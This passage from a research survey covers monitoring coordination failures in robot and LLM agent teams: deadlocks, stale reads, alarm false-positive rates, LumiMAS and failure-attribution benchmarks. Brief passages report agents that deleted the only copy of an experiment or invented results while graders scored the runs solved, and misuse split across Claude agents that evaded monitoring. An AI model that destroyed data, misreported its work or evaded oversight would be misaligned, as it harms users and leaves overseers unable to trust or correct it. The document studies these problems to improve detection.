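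Grouping kept computing time and the number of messages manageable as the team grew. Asking only about beliefs that members' plans had in common did little to reduce messages, because teammates' plans depended on mostly the same facts. *Coordination diagnostic algorithms for teams of situated agents*, a 2011 journal article, also reports that a combination of these techniques scaled well in two settings.

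The method assumes that members with the same role and plan have the same beliefs. This can be wrong if a plan can end for either of two reasons, but Kalech and Kaminka expect such cases to be very rare. A more serious problem is that the diagnosing agent has to contact every member. In the original example, a broken receiver could have caused the disagreement, and it would also have prevented the attacker from receiving the diagnosing agent's question.

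Kalech and Kaminka, in *Model-based Diagnosis of Multi-agent Systems*, instead look for the smallest set of faulty agents that would explain the disagreement. If one attacker waits while the other two pilots join up, the waiting attacker is the suspect. If both attackers wait, the smallest explanation is a single fault in the scout, perhaps in its transmitter. Both attackers would also wait if their receivers were broken, so the smallest explanation is only a starting point.

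### Teams whose members should do different things

Agreement can itself be a failure, as in one version of the helicopters' attack, where no two pilots were supposed to fire at the same time. Kaminka and Tambe showed that the same comparison works for such rules, but the guarantees are reversed. The least coherent combination produces no false alarms, and the most coherent one detects every violation.

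Lindner, Kalech and Kaminka, in *Detecting Coordination Failures by Observing Groups*, extended detection to more complicated rules. Their example is a shop with six workers, each of whom can be in one of eight states, such as selling, guarding or taking a break. The shop allows only some of the 262,144 possible combinations. For instance, the storekeeper has to take over as guard when the guard is away.

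A table represents each rule, with a row for each worker, a column for each state, and 1s marking the allowed states. A second table uses 1s to mark the states that fit what each worker is doing. The monitor keeps only the 1s that appear in both tables. If any worker's row then has no 1s left, no allowed combination of states fits what the workers are doing, and the monitor raises an alarm.

One such table has only 48 cells but can cover many combinations, 128 in one of the paper's examples. Complicated rules need several tables, and the team has failed only if none of them fits. The method is therefore fast when a few tables can describe the rules, but the number of tables could become very large.

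### What the monitor has to know

All these methods require a description of how the team is supposed to work. For the methods that compare plans, this is a library of the members' possible plans, with the shared ones marked. If a pilot follows a plan that isn't in the library, the guarantee against false alarms no longer holds. If the designer forgets to mark a plan as shared, the monitor won't detect disagreements about it.

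This requirement was reasonable for the helicopter and evacuation teams because their developers had already written the plans and marked the shared ones for STEAM. Kaminka argues that describing correct behaviour is also more practical than listing possible failures, because a large team can disagree in far more ways than it can agree.

However, a team can agree and still fail. If the scout never finds the enemy, all three pilots keep following the plan to wait at the waypoint, and the monitor detects nothing wrong. The monitor would also have missed the company in Tambe's list whose orders didn't assign a scout, because all its members agreed to wait. To catch these failures, a monitor would also have to check whether the team was making progress.

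## Signals that could reveal coordination failure in LLM teams

Tambe's helicopter pilots had to work out their teammates' plans from how they flew. A team of LLM agents is easier to observe, because software can record every file an agent opens, every message it sends and every lock it takes. Several coordination failures leave traces that a program can count, so a monitor can look for these failures without knowing the team's plan.

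### What the log has to contain

The ordinary history of a code repository is not enough to reveal coordination failures, because it lists the changes that agents saved but not the claims that the system refused or the work that agents abandoned. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) describes grite, a tool that records what this history omits. For each action on a shared task, grite logs the agent, the time, the task, whether the action overwrote another agent's value or repeated finished work, and what happened to any request for a lock.

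Detecting stale reads requires a record of what agents read as well as what they changed. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, records the values an agent read, the values it later wrote, and the time of each read and write.

The table gives signals for each failure. "Tested" means that researchers or developers have computed the signal for real LLM agents.

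| Failure | Signal | Log it needs | What it misses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost token | Time since the lock's holder last did anything | Claims, renewals and releases; all agents' actions | A holder that is stuck but still active | Proposed |
| Deadlock | A cycle in the graph of who waits for whom | Who holds each resource and who has asked for it | Waits that nobody records | Tested in a game, otherwise proposed |
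| Conflicting commitments | Two open claims on one task; edits based on old versions; incompatible stated goals | Claims, file versions read and written, goals | The same task under two names; unstated goals | Edits tested, goals proposed |
| Cascades and churn | Reassignments or reverted edits per completed task | Each task's past owners; file versions | Whether a change was useful | Proposed |
| Contention | Completed tasks per agent as the team grows | Completions, waits and refused requests | Whether the tasks became harder | Tested as a diagnosis, not as an alarm |
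| Correlated choice | Share of pairs of agents that chose the same plan | Each agent's plan before it sees the others' | The same mistake in different plans | Measured afterwards, not as an alarm |

### Signals that researchers have tried

The stale-read detector has the most direct test. It raises a flag when one agent reads a value and another agent changes it before the first writes its result. In Khan's 300 sessions with GPT-4o, it fired in 1% of planning sessions, 35% of triage sessions and 100% of editing sessions. Khan designed the planning and editing tasks to produce extreme results, so these figures do not show how common stale reads are. A flag shows only that an agent's information was out of date, and the agent might have done the same thing with fresh information.

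*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) counted how often agents edited a file at the same time and silently overwrote one another's changes. Teams that divided their own work had many such overwrites. They also had a median of 19 test failures, compared with four for teams assigned their work in advance.

An overwrite is not always harmful. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes a run in which two agents saved results under the same name, so one result replaced the other. Both agents had tasks they could complete alone, so neither needed the stored copy.

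Sarkar tested detectors for duplicated work, conflicting edits and repeatedly refused lock requests, but used simple programs in place of LLM agents. With 32 programs and no coordination, 78% of completed work repeated something a teammate had already finished. Locks reduced this only to 64%, because they prevent two agents from doing the same task at the same time but not one after the other. A shared record of finished tasks reduced it to zero. A monitor should compare new claims with finished tasks as well as open ones. Sarkar also defines detectors for abandoned claims and attempted deadlocks, but does not report results for them.

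Hasan and BusiReddyGari could detect deadlock directly from the state of the forks. A team doing real work would need a graph with an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent that holds what it needs. If the arrows form a loop, the agents in it are deadlocked.

One sign of contention is that adding agents barely increases output. If ten agents complete 30 tasks an hour and 20 agents complete 32, the second ten have added only 0.2 tasks an hour each. This could also happen because the easy tasks have run out, so the monitor needs to measure waiting time too. Yang and colleagues propose tracking how many agents can work at once without blocking one another and how often conflicts force them to start again. In Cursor's logs, Lin traced one slowdown to many agents simultaneously running the Git command that restores old versions of files.

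A monitor can check for correlated choice by counting how many pairs of agents made the same choice. In Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branches the same name, so at least 35% of pairs matched. If each agent had picked at random from 30 names, about 3% would have matched. Longer plans have to be compared by meaning, which is less exact than matching names.

### From raw events to an alarm

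Suppose five coding agents, A to E, produce the following log.

| Time | Agent | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A | Locks login.py |
| 10:01 | B | Locks database.py |
| 10:02 | C | Claims task 7, "export reports", and reads version 12 of report.py |
| 10:03 | D | Claims task 9, "add a download button", and reads version 12 of report.py |
| 10:04 | E | Claims task 4, "update the manual" |
| 10:06 | A | Asks for database.py and waits, because B holds it |
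| 10:07 | C | Saves report.py as version 13 and completes task 7 |
| 10:08 | B | Asks for login.py and waits, because A holds it |
| 10:09 | E | Edits the manual |
| 10:12 | D | Saves report.py as version 14, based on version 12, and completes task 9 |

C and D then start other tasks, while A, B and E do nothing more. The monitor checks the log every minute using three rules:

1. Report a deadlock if a cycle of waiting agents has lasted two minutes.
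2. Report a stale read if an agent saves a file based on anything but the latest version.
3. Report a possible lost token if an agent holding a lock or task has done nothing for 15 minutes, unless it belongs to a cycle already reported.

At 10:08 the graph has arrows from A to B and from B to A. The cycle is still there at 10:10, so the monitor reports a deadlock. The two-minute delay gives the agents a chance to resolve the problem themselves.

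At 10:12 the monitor reports D's edit because report.py was already at version 13. D's version has probably erased C's work. Both agents recorded their tasks as complete, and comparing task names would have missed the problem because tasks 7 and 9 sound unrelated.

A has reached the 15-minute inactivity limit by 10:21, and B reaches it at 10:23. The monitor doesn't report either as a lost token, because the deadlock already explains why they stopped. E reaches the limit at 10:24, and the monitor reports that task 4 may be abandoned.

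That alarm could be wrong, because E might be running a long test. A cautious monitor would ask E for a reply before reassigning the task. The version numbers do prove that D used an old version, but someone still has to check whether the edit did any damage.

These rules would miss some very long waits. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague where to find some code. It sent the question to the wrong person, then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting. It stayed active, and its colleague was not waiting for it, so there was no cycle. A limit on the length of any single wait would have caught the problem.

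### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor that seems accurate can still be wrong most of the time if failures are rare. Suppose 1% of one-minute windows contain a failure, and the monitor catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the sound windows. The probability that an alarm is correct is

$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.01}{0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.15$$

A week has about 10,000 such windows, and about 100 of them contain a failure. The monitor catches 90 of those failures, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 windows without one. The team's operator therefore gets 585 alarms a week, or more than 80 a day, and about 15% are correct.

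Reducing false alarms raises the share of alarms that are correct far more than catching the last few failures does. If the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.5% of sound windows, about 65% of its alarms would be correct. If it instead caught every failure but still flagged 5% of sound windows, that share would rise only to about 17%.

Requiring two alarms in a row is less useful when false alarms are correlated, as they often are. For example, an agent running a 20-minute test looks inactive in every window until the test ends. How accurate a monitor needs to be depends on what happens after an alarm. Asking an agent for a status report takes little effort, so many false alarms may be acceptable, but reassigning a task that an agent is still working on duplicates the work.

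### A monitor for the whole team

Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025) say in *LumiMAS* that most tools for observing LLM teams analyse each agent separately. Their system, also called LumiMAS, follows the whole team. It logs when each agent starts and finishes, and every model call and tool use. A neural network learns to reconstruct the logs of normal runs, using measurements such as running time as well as the meaning of the agents' text. If it reconstructs a new log badly, LumiMAS treats the run as abnormal.

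Across the five applications in the main tests, LumiMAS caught 77% of faulty runs on average and wrongly flagged 27% of normal ones. Its accuracy was 94% for malicious instructions hidden in web pages but only 48% for false information planted in a database, which is no better than guessing.

About 75% of the alarms were correct in tests where half the runs were faulty. If only 1% of runs were faulty, the same error rates would make about 3% of alarms correct. Solomon and colleagues added an LLM agent that reviews each alarm, which cut false alarms by about 60%. With 1% of runs faulty, only about 7% of alarms would then be correct, even if the agent never dismissed a real failure.

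The LumiMAS tests covered hallucinations, bias and attacks, but not forgotten locks or deadlocks. They also used two small, older models, GPT-4o mini and o3-mini. LumiMAS might detect a deadlock because the run would take unusually long, but it couldn't directly tell a deadlock from a slow task. It also needs training on normal runs of each application, and the developers collected more than 2,000 for each. A team building a new product may never repeat the same job often enough to produce that many runs.

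### Comparing plans without a plan library

The robot monitors based on coherence and YOYO relied on a library of plans. LLM agents invent their plans as they go, so no such library can be complete.

Agents could instead declare their plans in a set format. Before starting, each agent would state its goal, the files it will change, the results it needs from other agents, and its stopping conditions. A monitoring program could then compare the entries. Anthropic's three migration agents would each have declared a different target language for the same code (Rust, Go and TypeScript), and the monitor could have reported the conflict before any agent changed the code.

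As with subteams of robots, the monitor should compare only what members are supposed to share, such as what a shared function does.

A declaration may be wrong or go out of date. Khatua and colleagues found broken promises in about a third of the failed pairs they examined, so the monitor also has to compare each declaration with the agent's edits. Detecting an edit to an undeclared file is easy, but checking whether the code does what the agent said it would is harder.

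Requiring plans could also make the work worse. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes a study of 10,000 runs that treats departures from a plan as a separate type of failure. The study found that a badly specified plan did more harm than no plan. A form that covers only shared results and files would leave agents freer to change their methods.

A second model could instead infer the plans from the log, much as OVERSEER followed evacuation teams from their messages. It would have far more text than OVERSEER had, but it could misread an agent's intentions. In the closest test so far, *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) used a model to judge which steps of a run depend on, repeat, contradict or repair earlier ones. It used these links to explain failed runs, not to detect disagreement while a team was working. Using declared or inferred plans as an alarm for LLM teams remains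 a proposal.

### Finding the agent and step responsible

Researchers have done much more work on failure attribution, which means identifying the agent and step responsible in a run known to have failed. The Who&When benchmark, released in 2025, has 184 failed runs of LLM teams. For each run, people judged which agent was responsible and which mistake was decisive, meaning that correcting it would have made the run succeed.

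*AgenTracer* reports poor early results, with leading reasoning models generally below 10% accuracy. The paper also presents a small model trained for the task, which outperformed much larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18%.

BLADE, from October 2026, looks for the point where an agent misused information. In one failed run, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and later agents repeated the mistake. BLADE works in three stages:

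1. It estimates which earlier steps each step relies on.
2. For up to two of those sources per step, it checks whether the agent used the information correctly.
3. It passes these findings to a final judgement that considers the whole run and can blame any step.

The table shows BLADE's accuracy. The last three sets come from *Who&When Pro*, a larger benchmark in which researchers inserted an error into a run that had been going well.

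| Test set | Type of error | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built teams | Natural | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Who&When, automatically built teams | Natural | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Magentic-One | Inserted | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| DyLAN | Inserted | 59.2% | 56.6% |
| MetaGPT | Inserted | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Average | | 66.8% | 57.6% |

When given the whole run, the same model identified the decisive step correctly 52.0% of the time on average, and the extra stages added 5.6 percentage points. Guo and colleagues separated the effects in four sets. Information about dependencies alone gave mixed results, while the checks on how agents used that information added 2.4 to 3.4 points.

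A method that is good at finding inserted errors may not be as good at finding natural ones. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined a text-game agent from Who&When Pro. A simple classifier that read each step's words in isolation found the inserted error in every run, while Claude Sonnet 5, given the whole run, found it in 57% of runs. The inserted errors evidently had recognisable wording. On a different benchmark, a similar classifier found 66% of inserted errors but only 20% of natural ones, whereas GPT-4.1 found 48% of inserted errors and 55% of natural ones.

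This may explain two results that seem to conflict. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes attribution in Who&When Pro's single-agent runs as nearly saturated. But in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested six leading models on long single-agent runs with natural errors, and the best found the first mistake in only 27% of software runs and 32% of computer-use runs. A much smaller model that they trained on such runs did better. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the source of the errors may not explain the whole gap.

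Models do better on simpler questions when they can run the code themselves. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, a judge that could run the code decided whether a failure came from the agent or from a defect in the task. Its agreement with people, corrected for chance, was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.93 between human annotators.

The human labels in Who&When are also imperfect. Wang and colleagues checked them for 25 of the runs that ended early because a content filter stopped the orchestrator. In 21 of these, the labels blame an agent other than the orchestrator. An attribution method could therefore score highly by blaming the wrong part of the system.

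Coordination failures fit this approach badly because they may have no single wrong step. *ReCast* (2026) notes that Who&When Pro includes coordination errors, but each run still has one responsible agent and one decisive step. In the worked log, A and B each made a reasonable request, and the deadlock arose only from the two requests together. Abandoned tasks are similarly hard to label. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found no harmful action to label when an agent failed by leaving something out, so it labelled the point where the agent gave up. For a lost token, that point may be long after the holder stopped working.

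### What monitors cannot see, and what they cost

Attribution starts only after someone knows a run has failed. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with damaged messages, many failures gave no immediate signal. Rahman and colleagues found runs that graders had scored as solved even though the agent had deleted data or invented a result. In one, an agent made room on a full disk by deleting the only copy of a long experiment. Checking outcomes would miss this, and counting locks would miss it too because the agent broke no rule about sharing.

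Monitors that follow one agent at a time can miss harm that a group causes together. Anderson believes all current monitoring protocols track agents individually, although LumiMAS is an exception in research. He points to a hacking group that split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents, which Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch. That was deliberate misuse, but accidental conflicts can be just as hard to spot from a single agent's record. In the worked log, D's record alone shows that it read a file, edited it and finished its task.

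A monitor that uses the same model as the team may make the same mistakes, such as misreading an instruction. Anderson recommends using a different model, ideally from a different family. Even a different model cannot check a worker's summary if it receives nothing else. Tracking lock times and file versions avoids both problems because it does not depend on any model's judgement.

Having a model read everything a large team produces takes a lot of computing time. In the LumiMAS tests, the fastest LLM judges took 8.4 seconds on average to assess a run, compared with 0.06 seconds for LumiMAS. If an LLM judge took 8.4 seconds over each of the 10 million tool calls that Cursor's agents made in a week, about 140 judges would have to run continuously to keep up.

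A monitor can save money by computing the simple signals for every event and having a model read only the parts that look suspicious. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that this need not reduce accuracy. BLADE checked only 13% to 23% as many exchanges of information as a version that checked them all, and did at least as well on three test sets. Analyzing 1,228 failed runs cost about $1.90 in total. However, most of these runs were much shorter than Cursor's, and a selective monitor can still miss a failure that its simple signals don't detect.

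A correct alarm helps only if someone fixes the cause. In 31% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent or tool detected that something was wrong, but no response fully corrected the error. Typically, the orchestrator detected a loop and chose a different next action but kept the false belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned. Srinivasan and colleagues' teams did better when one agent was responsible for the safety of the whole program. An alarm should likewise go to a specific agent or person with the authority to change the plan.
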